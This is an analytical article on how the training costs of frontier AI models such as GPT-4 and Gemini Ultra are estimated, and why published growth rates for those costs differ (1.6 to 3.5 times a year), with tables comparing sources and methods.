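Cottier and colleagues estimate that a fourth-generation TPU, from 2021, cost between about $2,200, based on manufacturing cost, and about $12,100, based on the price of an equivalent GPU. For the low figure, they start with the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia H100 cluster, about $8,665 per GPU. They multiply this by 0.28 because the TPU has 28 percent of the H100's speed, then by 1.48 because the same speed cost more in 2021, and finally subtract the cost of the server.

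The low number omits the cost of designing the chip, the higher unit costs of smaller production volumes, and the expense of working with Broadcom, Google's partner in developing TPUs. The high one includes the chipmaker's profit margin, which Google doesn't pay on its own chips, so the study uses a figure between them, about $5,200.

The table compares the cost of one hour on each type of chip. It assumes that OpenAI used A100s for GPT-4, that Google used fourth-generation TPUs for Gemini Ultra, and that the TPUs were two years old when training began. The electricity costs are rough assumptions.

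| | GPT-4 (A100) | Gemini Ultra (TPU v4) |
|---|---|---|
| Price or estimated cost of the chip | $15,000 | $5,200 |
| With server and network | $30,600 | $10,400 |
| Value when training began | $17,400 | $5,500 |
| Wear per hour | 64 cents | 20 cents |
| Electricity per hour | 5 cents | 2 cents |
| Rental price that the AI Index figure implies | $1.40 | $1.40 |

A customer would have paid about the same to rent either chip, but an hour on a TPU cost its owner less than a third of what an hour on an A100 cost. The TPU is only slightly slower, at about 277 trillion FLOP per second against the A100's 312 trillion. Google's advantage in this calculation therefore comes almost entirely from the assumption that it gets chips at $5,200 each.

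That assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The estimate for Gemini Ultra falls from $30 million to about $14 million with the low chip price and rises to about $67 million with the high one. The study's full uncertainty range for TPU-trained models is 0.2 to 5 times the estimate, or $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra, so even the top of the range is below $191 million.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that Gemini Ultra's cluster needed about 35 megawatts of power, the most of any model in their sample. This estimate depends on the number and type of chips but not on their price, so the $30 million figure does not mean that Gemini Ultra was a smaller run than GPT-4.

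The $30 million figure is a much better estimate of what Google spent on the run than $191 million. The higher figure could still be a rough measure of the revenue Google gave up by using its TPUs for Gemini instead of renting them to customers. But Google probably could not have rented out so many chips at once without cutting the price.

The same pattern appears with PaLM, an earlier Google model. The AI Index estimates its cost at $12.4 million, nearly four times the $3.2 million in Epoch AI's 2023 report. For Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia trained on GPUs, the AI Index estimates $6.4 million, about twice the 2023 report's figure of $3.0 million at actual chip prices.

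Google disclosed that it used TPUs and named 941 contributors, but it did not disclose how many chips it used or for how long. The contributor list makes the cost of the whole project especially uncertain. Cottier and colleagues estimate that staff account for 49 percent of Gemini Ultra's development cost, the highest share of the four models, but they suspect that this figure is too high. Taken at face value, their estimates put the final run at $30 million, hardware and energy for the whole project at about $66 million, and the total with staff at about $130 million.

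### The figures side by side

| Model | Figure | Source | Date | Cost definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $4.6 million | Li | 2020 | Final run, cloud price |
| GPT-3 | $11.5–27.6 million | TechTalks | 2020 | Final run at cloud price, plus research |
| GPT-3 | $0.7 million | Epoch AI | 2023 | Final run, wear on chips at average GPU prices |
| GPT-3 | $1.1 million | Epoch AI | 2023 | Final run, wear on chips at the V100's price |
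| GPT-3 | $4.3 million | Stanford HAI | 2024 | Final run, cloud price |
| GPT-3 | $4 million | Cottier and colleagues | 2024 | Whole development, amortized hardware |
| GPT-4 | More than $100 million | Altman, according to Kundu | 2023 | Not specified |
| GPT-4 | $78 million | Stanford HAI | 2024 | Final run, cloud price |
| GPT-4 | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues | 2024 | Final run, amortized hardware and energy |
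| GPT-4 | $90 million | Cottier and colleagues | 2024 | Whole development, amortized hardware |
| GPT-4 | $800 million | Cottier and colleagues | 2024 | Hardware acquisition |
| Gemini Ultra | $191 million | Stanford HAI | 2024 | Final run, cloud price |
| Gemini Ultra | $30 million | Cottier and colleagues | 2024 | Final run, amortized hardware and energy |

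## How was the growth rate of 2.4 times a year measured?

The rate is the slope of a line through the estimated costs of 41 AI models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. Cottier and colleagues first published it in May 2024, using 45 models. They later revised the sample and several results, but the rate stayed at 2.4.

### Choosing the models

The study starts from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which then had 796 entries. A model counts as notable if it set a new best result on a recognised benchmark, gathered 1,000 citations, had a million monthly users or was of similar historical importance. Cottier and colleagues kept the 276 models that had a compute estimate and came out between 1 October 2015 and 31 December 2023. They chose the start date because earlier research on compute trends had dated the beginning of large-scale machine learning to that time.

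Of these, a model counted as frontier if it was among the top ten by training compute when it was released. The compute needed to qualify rises over time, but a model that qualified stays in the sample even if ten larger ones appeared a month later. The small systems of 2016 therefore still form the early end of the trend line.

The tenth-largest model can be far smaller than the largest. PolyNet, an image-recognition network from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, was in the first version's sample. Epoch AI estimates that it used 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in November 2016, about 1 percent of what Google's translation system GNMT had used two months earlier.

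The ranking also depends on compute figures that are often estimates. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, records labeled "confident" should be right within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within 10 and "speculative" ones within 30. Errors of this size could easily move a model near tenth place into or out of the top ten.

### Pricing a run

Cottier and colleagues collected 142 hardware prices from 2015 to 2023, 90 for rental and 52 for purchase, covering 24 types of chip. With only about two purchase prices per type, they could not follow each chip's market value over time. Instead, they took the earliest known price and calculated later values using the fixed depreciation rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year.

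BLOOM, the open language model from 2022, is a good example because its chip-hours are known.

1. **Installed price.** As in the GPT-4 estimate, an A100 with its share of the server and network cost $30,600.
2. **Value at the start.** The study assumes that buyers receive a GPU 90 days after it goes on the market. Where the start of training is unknown, it counts back from publication by the length of the run plus 60 days. If the length is unknown too, it uses 33 days, the median of the known cases. BLOOM's paper appeared in November 2022 and training took about three and a half months, so the chips, like GPT-4's, were about 1.75 years old at the start and worth $17,400 each.
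3. **Wear.** The study uses 1,161,261 chip-hours for BLOOM, or 133 chip-years. At a loss of 32.2 percent a year, the run used up about $740,000 of hardware value.
4. **Energy.** With a rated power of 0.8 kilowatts per chip, an average draw of 75 percent, another 25 percent for cooling and power distribution, and a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, BLOOM's electricity cost about $70,000.

The total is $0.81 million, in line with the study's own $0.8 million.

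The method makes two simplifications, and neither matters much. It applies the starting rate of depreciation to the whole run, although the chips lose less value per day as their price falls. For a three-month run, this overstates depreciation by about 4 percent. The method also ignores hardware failures. BLOOM's cluster of 384 chips had one or two failures a week, so even if each failure had destroyed a chip, a chip's expected life would have been 3.7 years. Nvidia repairs or replaces defective chips under warranty, which makes the real loss smaller.

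On average across the sample, chips account for 44 percent of the cost, other server components for 29 percent, the network for 17 percent and energy for the remainder. The adjustment to 2023 dollars uses the US consumer price index, according to Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2024), which republishes the estimates.

### The fitted growth rates

| Cost measure | Revised version | First version |
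|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware plus energy | 2.4 times a year, 41 models | 2.4 times, 45 models |
| The same, without TPU-trained models | 3.0 times, 22 models | 2.9 times, 23 models |
| Cloud price | 2.5 times, 36 models | 2.6 times, 40 models |
| Hardware acquisition | 2.5 times | 2.5 times, 40 models |

The main estimate of 2.4 times a year has a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Because growth compounds, eight years at these rates would multiply costs by anywhere from about 260 to about 5,000, compared with about 1,100 at the main rate.

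The cloud-price rate is close to the main one. In the first version, where the rates were 2.6 and 2.4, Cottier and colleagues found that the difference could well be due to chance (p = 0.13). They take the agreement as a sign that the trend is robust. It shows that the choice of chip-hour price makes little difference to the growth rate, but it doesn't test the number of chip-hours, because both methods multiply their prices by the same numbers.

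Acquisition cost depends on the number of chips rather than chip-hours, so it gives a somewhat more independent check. The study's estimate of the power a training cluster needs is more independent still, because it uses no prices. Power grew 2.2 times a year in the revised version, with a 90 percent interval of 1.9 to 2.6. But the number of chips comes from the same developer disclosures and press reports as the chip-hours, and the developers who disclose least are often the ones with the largest runs.

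Of the changes in the table, only removing the TPU-trained models clearly alters the result. The rise was statistically significant in the first version (p < 0.01), and the revised figure of 3.0 times a year is just outside the main rate's interval. The study's flat TPU prices may be part of the reason.

The mix of models probably explains another part of the difference. The sample included DeepMind's expensive Go programs, whose self-play ran on TPUs. Excluding TPU-trained models should remove these programs, which lowers the early end of the trend line and makes it steeper, regardless of what TPUs cost. The 3.0 figure may be a better guide for a developer that buys Nvidia chips, but it is based on only 22 models. The first version's 95 percent interval for this group was 2.3 to 3.8.

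### The projection to a billion dollars

Cottier and colleagues conclude that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. They apply the fitted rate to GPT-4, the most expensive model in the sample at $40 million. Starting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, costs growing 2.4 times a year reach $1 billion in late 2026. At 2.9 times a year they reach it in early 2026, and at 2.0 times in late 2027.

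This projection combines the cost of the most expensive model with the growth rate of a typical top-ten model, and the two kinds of model may grow in cost at different rates. The study's most expensive model of 2017 is AlphaGo Zero, at $600,000 (Epoch AI's 2023 report had put it at $1.5 million). From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, the highest cost grew by only 2.2 times a year. At that rate, the first billion-dollar run would come in the first half of 2027, so using the growth rate of the most expensive models hardly changes the projection. The projection depends much more on the $40 million estimate for GPT-4, which could be wrong by a factor of three or four. According to the study, the date could come sooner, because cloud prices and press reports both suggest higher costs.

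### How far models scatter around the line

The main fit has an R-squared of 0.58, so a model's release date accounts for 58 percent of the variance in the logarithm of its cost.

To express the scatter in dollars, one also needs to know how widely the release dates are spread. Our World in Data (2024) lists the models and dates behind the first version's main chart, and the dates have a standard deviation of about 2.2 years. If the revised sample is similar, the calculation is:

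*spread due to the trend = 0.38 OOMs per year × 2.2 years ≈ 0.85 OOMs*

*scatter around the line = 0.85 × √(0.42 ÷ 0.58) ≈ 0.72 OOMs*

A scatter of 0.72 orders of magnitude is a factor of about five, so roughly two thirds of the models should have cost between a fifth of the trend value and five times it. The trend takes nearly two years to grow by a factor of five, so it is a poor predictor of any one model's cost.

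The early models differed widely in cost. Epoch AI estimates that GNMT cost $200,000 in September 2016, the image-recognition network Xception cost $10,000 in October, and PolyNet cost $600 in November. GNMT cost 330 times as much as PolyNet, mostly because it used 100 times the compute. Its estimated cost per operation was also about three times as high.

Most of the scatter around the line probably exists because some developers in the top ten spent much more than others. Errors in the cost estimates are too small to explain it. The study's 90 percent range for a GPU-trained model, 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.34 orders of magnitude. For TPU-trained models, the standard deviation is about 0.43. Even if every model's error were independent, errors of that size would produce only a fifth to a third of the variance around the line.

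The slope can still be fairly precise because it is fitted to 41 models spread over eight years. The scatter gives a standard error of 0.72 ÷ (2.2 × √41), or about 0.05 OOMs a year. The resulting 90 percent interval is 2.0 to 2.9 times a year, the same as the published one.

R-squared also depends on how long a period the data cover. If the data covered four years instead of eight, with the same growth rate and scatter, R-squared would be only about 0.26. This makes it hard to tell from a few years of data whether the growth rate has changed.

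### Which choices change the slope

Cottier and colleagues repeated the analysis with different assumptions. Some of these changed the growth rate, while others raised or lowered all the costs and left the growth rate about the same.

| Choice | Growth rate | Estimated costs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of top 10 | Similar | Different sample |
| Only models far above the compute trend | Lower | Different sample |
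| No TPU-trained models | 3.0 instead of 2.4 | Different sample |
| Cloud prices | 2.5 | About twice as high |
| Acquisition cost | 2.5 | 10 to 100 times as high |
| Depreciation of 0.10 OOMs a year | No significant change | 15 percent lower |
| Depreciation of 0.18 OOMs a year | No significant change | 10 percent higher |
| Depreciation of 0.30 OOMs a year | No significant change | 30 percent higher |
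| Chips older when training starts | No change | 4 percent lower |
| Chips newer when training starts | No change | 10 percent higher |

The choice of ten models is a compromise. A top-three rule stays closer to the frontier but leaves few data points to fit, while a top-twenty rule includes models further behind. The choice has little effect on the estimated growth rate.

The rule for selecting models matters more. One alternative fits a trend to the compute of all models and keeps the 20 percent furthest above it. This produces a flatter cost trend because it leaves out many early models and keeps only the large, expensive ones.

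GNMT, Xception, PolyNet and MoE (a $4,000 language model from Google and Jagiellonian University) were released between September 2016 and January 2017. Their typical cost (the geometric mean) is about $8,300. If GNMT were the only one of the four selected, the starting point would be $200,000, or 24 times higher, and growth from there to the end of 2023 would be about 1.5 times a year instead of 2.4. This is an extreme case, but it shows how much the growth rate depends on a few cheap systems from 2016.

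Cottier and colleagues prefer the top-ten rule because it depends only on whether the database contains the largest models. Under a rule based on the overall trend, adding a hundred small models could change which large ones qualify. That is a good reason to prefer the top-ten rule, but it doesn't settle whether PolyNet belongs in the same trend as GPT-4. Someone interested in how fast a leading developer's budget grew would want to leave PolyNet out.

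### Why depreciation makes so little difference

Faster depreciation has two opposite effects on amortized cost. The chip is worth less when training begins, but it loses a larger share of that value during the run. At a rate of 0.10 orders of magnitude a year, a chip that is 1.75 years old is worth 67 percent of its original price and loses 23 percent of that value per year of use. At 0.18, it is worth 48 percent and loses 41 percent of that value per year. Nearly doubling the rate therefore raises the cost of a year's use only from 15 to 20 percent of the original price.

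The growth rate would change only if developers had moved steadily towards older or newer chips over the period. Cottier and colleagues tested their assumptions about purchase and start dates in two ways. To make the chips older, they removed the 90-day delivery time and shifted the default start of training by 15 days. To make them newer, they doubled the delivery time to 180 days and shifted the start by 60 days in the other direction. The growth rate stayed the same both times. But each test shifted all the models in the same direction, so neither could have revealed a gradual change in the age of chips.

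The range of depreciation rates may be too narrow at the lower end. The standard rate of 0.14 and the alternatives of 0.10 and 0.18 describe GPU progress in 32-bit calculations. Chips have improved faster in the less precise formats that developers now use for training, which is one argument for a higher rate. The 0.30 test is based on Nvidia's claim that single-chip performance at running models had risen a thousandfold in ten years.

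In the study's own price table, the price of a new A100 fell from $15,000 in 2020 to $12,500 in 2022. That is a fall of 17 percent, or about 0.04 OOMs a year, whereas the standard rate implies a fall of nearly 50 percent over the same period. At the slower rate, the hardware cost of a run on chips 1.75 years old would be less than half the study's estimate. A used chip sells for less than a new one, so the true loss of value was probably larger than the fall in the price of new chips. Even so, the table is a reason to doubt that the amortized figures are as insensitive to depreciation as the tests suggest. The growth rate should be less affected, provided the error is similar for early and late models.

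### What changed between versions

The revised interval of 2.0 to 2.9 is narrower than the original 2.0 to 3.1 because it covers 90 percent rather than 95 percent. At 90 percent, the original interval would also have been about 2.0 to 2.9, so the revision didn't make the growth rate more certain. R-squared fell slightly, from 0.61 to 0.58.

The revised paper also gives two growth rates for when TPU-trained models are excluded, 2.9 times a year in the text and 3.0 in the results table. The first version has 2.9 in both places, so the figure in the text was probably left over from it. The difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number, but it explains why both are quoted. The summary by Cottier and colleagues on Epoch AI's website still has the first version's figures, and its opening line gives the growth rate as 2 to 3 times a year.

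The sample of models has changed more than the headline growth rate. The first version's list in Our World in Data includes PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, and also Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM, which Google made by training PaLM a little further. That extra training was too small to put them in the top ten, so the ranking must have counted PaLM's own compute for each of them, which put the same training run in the sample four times.

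A later edition of the same dataset, Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025), has none of these three. It extends to models from 2025, but it also differs for the years the study covers. Of the original 45 models, 23 remain under the same name and two appear as a different version. The other 20 are missing, including PolyNet, and so are BLOOM and OPT-175B, the two models that Cottier and colleagues used to check their estimates against reported costs. The later edition also adds three models from 2023: Claude 2, Amazon Titan and GPT-4 Turbo.

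A model's rank at release can change only when someone adds a missing competitor or corrects a compute estimate. Some of the 20 models that dropped out may instead have been removed because they no longer had a usable cost estimate. More than 40 percent of the original sample was gone within a year and a half. An ordinary confidence interval accounts for chance variation between samples but not for systematic gaps in the database.

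In September 2025, Epoch AI's database page still gave the growth rate as 2.4 times a year, under a heading that gave a doubling time of eight months, which is equivalent to 2.8 times a year. Epoch AI's overview of AI trends, updated in November 2026, now gives 3.5 times a year.

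## Why do published growth rates differ?

Growth rates in current use range from about 1.6 times a year to the 3.5 times a year on Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard. Two older rates are higher. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated that the cost of the largest AI experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, or 5 to 8 times a year. A 2022 report by Lohn and Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) implied about ten times a year.

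| Source | Models | Period | Cost definition | Growth per year (90 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | Largest run of each year | 2012–2017 | Compute at hardware prices | 5 to 8 times |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Same compute trend | From 2012 | Compute at hardware prices | 10 times |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 124 notable systems | 2009–2022 | Wear on chips | 3.1 times (2.3–3.6) |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 25 large-scale systems | 2015–2022 | Wear on chips | 1.6 times (1.3–2.5) |
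| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | 41 models in the top ten by compute | 2015–2023 | Amortized hardware and energy | 2.4 times (2.0–2.9) |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | 22 of these, without TPU-trained models | 2015–2023 | Amortized hardware and energy | 3.0 times (2.4–3.7) |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | 36 models in the top ten | 2015–2023 | Cloud price | 2.5 times (2.1–3.1) |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | 40 models in the top ten | 2015–2023 | Hardware acquisition | 2.5 times (2.1–3.0) |
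| Epoch AI, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 3.5 times |

### Which models matters more than which price

The rates differ mainly because researchers followed different models over different years. How they priced each training run matters much less. In its 2023 report, Epoch AI priced the same 48 GPU-trained systems in two ways, using the average price-performance of all GPUs and using the prices of the chips each developer had used. The second method gave costs about twice as high, but both gave growth of 0.44 orders of magnitude (2.8 times) a year. Applying average prices to all 124 systems raised the rate to 0.51 orders of magnitude (3.2 times) a year. The report's headline rate of 0.49 is a weighted mixture of 0.51 and 0.44.

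Cottier and colleagues found that acquisition cost grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, faster than their figure for amortized cost implies. Amortized cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, but part of that growth came from training runs getting about 1.2 times longer each year, since a longer run uses up more of the same hardware's value. Acquisition cost should therefore grow more slowly, by a factor of 2.4 ÷ 1.2 = 2.0 a year. They attribute the discrepancy to the different models included in each analysis.

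Assumptions about falling hardware prices explain little of the disagreement either. The estimates by Carey, by Lohn and Musser, and in the 2023 report all combine a trend in training compute with a trend in hardware price-performance. Price-performance grows by 0.08 to 0.25 OOMs a year in these estimates, while compute grows by 0.4 for the large-scale systems to 1.1 in Lohn and Musser's report. The cost estimates therefore differ mostly because the compute trends differ, and those trends depend on which models and dates are chosen.

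### The 2018 estimate

Carey started from OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.5 months, or increasing tenfold in slightly less than a year. The price of computation had fallen tenfold every 4 years on the long-run trend, or every 12 years on the more recent one, so training costs rose a little more slowly than compute.

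Carey's notes contain a small error in combining the growth in compute with the fall in its price. Compute was growing by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, and falling prices offset 0.08 to 0.25 of that. But Carey subtracts the offset from 0.97, the number of years compute took to grow tenfold, instead of from 1.03. With this corrected, cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years, or 6- to 9-fold a year.

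That growth rate fits the years it covers well. AlexNet cost about $21 to train, including electricity, and Cottier and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero cost $600,000 five years later, an increase of nearly 8 times a year.

The trend didn't last, and Carey argued that it couldn't. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. If the trend continued from there, costs would reach $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, within about four and a half years. They would reach $200 billion, or 1 percent of US GDP, in five to six years. Carey called these dates upper bounds and noted that the trend might stop earlier.

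The trend in OpenAI's chart probably ended around the time OpenAI published it, in May 2018. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a note from 2021, reached this conclusion by adding later large experiments to the chart. Costs also grew far more slowly after AlphaGo Zero. The estimated hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development is $90 million, nine times Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero. Both figures include experiments. The two systems were five and a half years apart, so the cost grew only 1.5 times a year.

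Lohn and Musser used nearly the same compute trend as Carey four years later, when it was already out of date. According to Epoch AI, they seem to have extended the trend to 2021 and estimated that the most expensive training run that year cost $450 million. Epoch was 70 percent confident that every run in 2021 had cost less than a tenth of that. Its own highest estimate for the year was $3.0 million, for Megatron-Turing NLG.

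### Two growth rates from one report

People often quote growth rates from Epoch AI's 2023 report without saying which of its two samples they describe. Costs grew 3.1 times a year (0.49 orders of magnitude) across 124 notable systems, but only 1.6 times a year (0.2 orders of magnitude) across 25 "large-scale" systems. A system counted as large-scale if it used an unusually large amount of compute for its date. Epoch AI took most of the 25 from an earlier study of compute trends and added five more (Chinchilla, PaLM, OPT-175B, Parti and Minerva) by looking at the chart.

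Rounding understates the second rate. The report gives it to one significant figure because the sample was small, but its projections use 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, with a 90 percent interval of 0.16 to 0.34. That is growth by a factor of 1.8 a year, with an interval of 1.4 to 2.2.

Even with the large-scale line growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, the two lines can't both continue for long. In mid-2022, the line through all the systems was at $80,000 and the large-scale line was at $1 million. The report projects that by 2030 an average notable system would cost $500 million and a large-scale one $80 million, making the average system six times as expensive as a large one. The report acknowledges that the gap in growth rates can't last, but still takes the slower line as evidence that spending on the largest runs was growing more slowly than spending on notable systems as a whole.

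The large-scale line is flatter mostly because its selection rule excludes the cheap early systems, as does the similar rule that Cottier and colleagues tested. The line begins at $30,000 in October 2015, when the line through all the systems was at about $30. By mid-2022, many developers were training large models, and the large-scale line was only about 12 times higher than the other.

AlphaGo Zero, the most extreme of the early systems, cost $1.5 million, about 17 times what the large-scale trend line gives for October 2017. Such a high early cost flattens the line. If the 25 systems were evenly spaced in time, removing AlphaGo Zero would add about 0.02 orders of magnitude a year to the slope. If AlphaGo Master, another early outlier, were equally far above the line, removing both would add about 0.05, and costs would grow by a factor of about 2.0 a year instead of 1.8.

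The Go programs flatten the trend line, but they explain only a small part of the gap between the two growth rates. The rest comes from the selection rule.

The sample also ends with Minerva, which came out in June 2022, nine months before GPT-4. At the cloud prices in Stanford's AI Index, GPT-4 cost about six times as much to train as PaLM, the model Minerva is based on. Because the sample has only 25 systems, one or two runs that expensive at the end would have made the trend line noticeably steeper.

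### How the starting year changes the rate

Epoch AI also fitted the cost trend to shorter periods, using all the notable systems from each period and average GPU prices.

| Period | Systems | OOMs per year (90 percent interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 to July 2022 | 124 | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 3.2 times |
| 2009 to August 2015 | 23 | 0.55 (0.34–0.75) | 3.5 times |
| September 2015 to 2022 | 101 | 0.44 (0.27–0.61) | 2.8 times |
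| 20 October 2017 to 2022 | 83 | 0.58 (0.35–0.80) | 3.8 times |

The point estimates suggest that growth slowed after August 2015 and then sped up again, but their intervals overlap so much that growth could also have been steady throughout, at about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year.

The report starts its last period in October 2017 to leave out all four versions of AlphaGo. Starting then gives a growth rate of 3.8 times a year, compared with 2.8 when starting in September 2015. The later start also removes 14 other systems, so the difference can't be attributed to AlphaGo alone.

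The rates for systems with known Nvidia chips vary even more. Growth was 0.84 orders of magnitude a year (6.9 times) up to August 2015 and 0.35 (2.2 times) afterwards, and here the intervals don't overlap. But the early rate is based on only nine systems, and the report gives it little weight.

The starting year explains about half of the difference between the 2023 report's trend for all systems and the trend in the 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues. With average GPU prices, the 2023 report's trend is 0.51 orders of magnitude a year if the data start in 2009, and 0.44 if they start in September 2015. The 2024 study, whose data start in October 2015, found 0.38. The remaining difference of 0.06 is smaller than the uncertainty in either rate. The two results are therefore compatible over the same years, even though the 2023 trend covers all notable systems and the 2024 study covers only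 the ten largest at any time.

### From AlexNet to GPT-4

A simple way to calculate a growth rate is to take two famous models and ignore everything between them. AlexNet cost about $8 in autumn 2012 and GPT-4 about $40 million in March 2023:

*$40 million ÷ $8 = 5 million times, or 6.7 OOMs*

*6.7 OOMs ÷ 10.5 years = 0.64 OOMs a year, or 4.3 times a year*

This is much faster than 2.4 times a year, but the two rates don't conflict. Cottier and colleagues' series starts three years after AlexNet, so it leaves out the years when a few graphics cards were enough for a record-setting run. The 4.3 figure also averages growth of about 8 or 9 times a year up to AlphaGo Zero with growth of 2.2 times a year from then to GPT-4.

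Mistakes in the two costs matter surprisingly little over such a long time. The $8 covers only wear on the cards, and with electricity the rate falls to 4.0 times a year. If GPT-4 really cost four times the estimate, the rate rises to 5.0. The choice of starting model matters far more:

| Starting model | Estimated cost | Growth per year to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, autumn 2012 | $8 | 4.3 times |
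| Deep Speech 2, December 2015 | $550 | 4.7 times |
| GNMT, September 2016 | $200,000 | 2.3 times |
| PolyNet, November 2016 | $600 | 5.8 times |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | $600,000 | 2.2 times |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | $1.8 million | 3.0 times |

GNMT and PolyNet came out two months apart, but cost grew 2.3 times a year when measured from GNMT and 5.8 times a year when measured from PolyNet. Someone could therefore show either slow or fast growth by choosing a different, reasonable starting model. A regression avoids this problem by using every model on the list.

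### Where the 3.5 times a year comes from

Epoch AI gives the 3.5 figure in one sentence of the dashboard's introduction, without a sample, period, confidence interval, cost definition or method. It describes the dashboard's main figures better. For example, it specifies that the figure for training compute, 5 times a year, covers frontier language models since 2020.

Epoch AI appears not to have published any documentation for the 3.5 figure. The June 2024 version of its *Machine Learning Trends* dashboard gave cost growth of 2 to 3 times a year over the previous eight years and linked that figure to the 2024 study. A later list of Epoch AI's key findings gives a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 times a year for compute growth, but no growth rate for cost.

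The eight-month doubling time on Epoch's database page at least has a named source, *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024). It matches the doubling time that Cottier and colleagues report when they exclude TPU-trained models, and may have come from there. That analysis doesn't explain the 3.5 figure either, because its growth rate without those models is 3.0.

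Epoch AI's figure of 3.5 times a year for cost growth may be compute growth divided by the improvement in chips. Epoch's dashboard shows chip performance per dollar growing 1.49 times a year since 2023, and dividing compute growth of 5 times a year by 1.49 gives about 3.4. If Epoch calculated its figure in roughly this way, the uncertainty in compute growth alone gives a range of 2.7 to 4.0 times a year. The figure would then be derived from two trends measured over different periods, rather than from a line fitted to the estimated costs of individual models.

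In that case, the 3.5 would apply to language models since 2020. Such a series begins around GPT-3 and leaves out GNMT and the Go programs, which raise the early end of the older series. Growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 3.0 times a year, so a rate above 2.4 is plausible for this group. But restricting the series to recent language models probably adds only a few tenths to the rate. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of all notable models has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010. Dividing by the same 1.49 gives cost growth of 3.0 times a year, compared with 3.4 for the language models.

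Epoch's estimates for individual models don't support growth of 3.5 times a year so far. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record training cost in Epoch's database up to July 2026, using amortized hardware and energy costs. The record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, or about 2.0 times a year. At 2.4 times a year it would have risen about 18-fold, and at 3.5 times about 65-fold. This is weak evidence against the higher rate, because the database has cost estimates for only some models and may be missing the most expensive ones. Still, 2.4 is the better-supported rate for now, because Cottier and colleagues published the data and code behind it.

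### What the difference amounts to

If the cost of the most expensive training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, it would rise about 80-fold in five years, from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 to about $3.2 billion in March 2028. At 3.5 times a year (about 525-fold), it would reach $21 billion, and at 1.6 times a year, about $420 million.

Over longer periods, the choice of growth rate matters more than the starting cost. In a 2023 report, Epoch AI started from Minerva's cost of $3.27 million and calculated when a single run would cost $233 billion, or 1 percent of US GDP in 2021. The date is 2032 at the rate for all systems and 2047 at the rate for large-scale systems. A tenfold error in Minerva's cost would move the 2032 date by only two years.

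The report's own best guess for that date is 2040, based on future growth of 0.2 OOMs a year. This matches the measured rate for large-scale systems, but the report derived it differently. It combined the two measured rates into 0.39 OOMs a year, then cut this by about half, mainly in deference to a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that spending would double only every two years after 2025. The 0.2 behind the 2040 estimate is therefore a judgement about the future, and it is a mistake to quote it as a measured trend.

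## Why have costs grown more slowly than training compute?

The compute behind frontier models has grown 4 to 5 times a year in Epoch AI's summary of the trend, while the cost of training them has grown about 2.4 times a year. Both can be true because a dollar buys more computation each year. Simple arithmetic links the three quantities:

*growth in cost = growth in compute ÷ growth in useful computation per dollar*

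"Useful" computation means the operations that the chips actually perform during training, not their theoretical maximum. In orders of magnitude (OOMs), the division becomes a subtraction.

In its 2023 report, Epoch AI subtracted the growth in GPU price-performance, 0.12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, from the growth in training compute, 0.7 OOMs a year. That should leave cost growing by 0.58 OOMs, or 3.8 times, a year, but the line fitted to the cost estimates rose by only 0.51 OOMs, or 3.2 times, a year. The two results differ because the 0.7 is a rounded figure for 98 systems from an earlier study, while the cost line covers 124. For identical systems they would agree exactly, because Epoch calculated each system's cost by dividing its compute by the price-performance trend. The cost line rose by 0.51 OOMs a year and price-performance by 0.12, so compute must have grown by 0.63 OOMs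 a year in the larger group.

The later figures leave much more to explain. If compute grows 4 to 5 times a year and cost grows 2.4 times, each dollar buys 1.7 to 2.1 times as much computation as the year before, a gain of 0.22 to 0.32 OOMs a year. That is well above Moore's law, which Epoch AI puts at 0.15. The standard measure of GPU price-performance grows by only 0.14 OOMs a year, or 1.4 times, so something else must have contributed the remaining 0.08 to 0.18. Over eight years, that compounds to a factor of between 4.5 and 27.

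### Number formats and tensor cores

Most of the missing improvement comes from training with numbers that have fewer bits. The 0.14 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which compares the speed per dollar of 33 chips on 32-bit arithmetic. Over the last decade, however, developers moved most training from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and some of it to 8-bit. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip can process more of them per second. They are also less precise, but neural networks tolerate the lost precision well.

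Nvidia also added tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Epoch AI found that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is on average about 8 times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, and about 15 times as fast on the H100. A price-performance series based only on 32-bit arithmetic doesn't include these gains.

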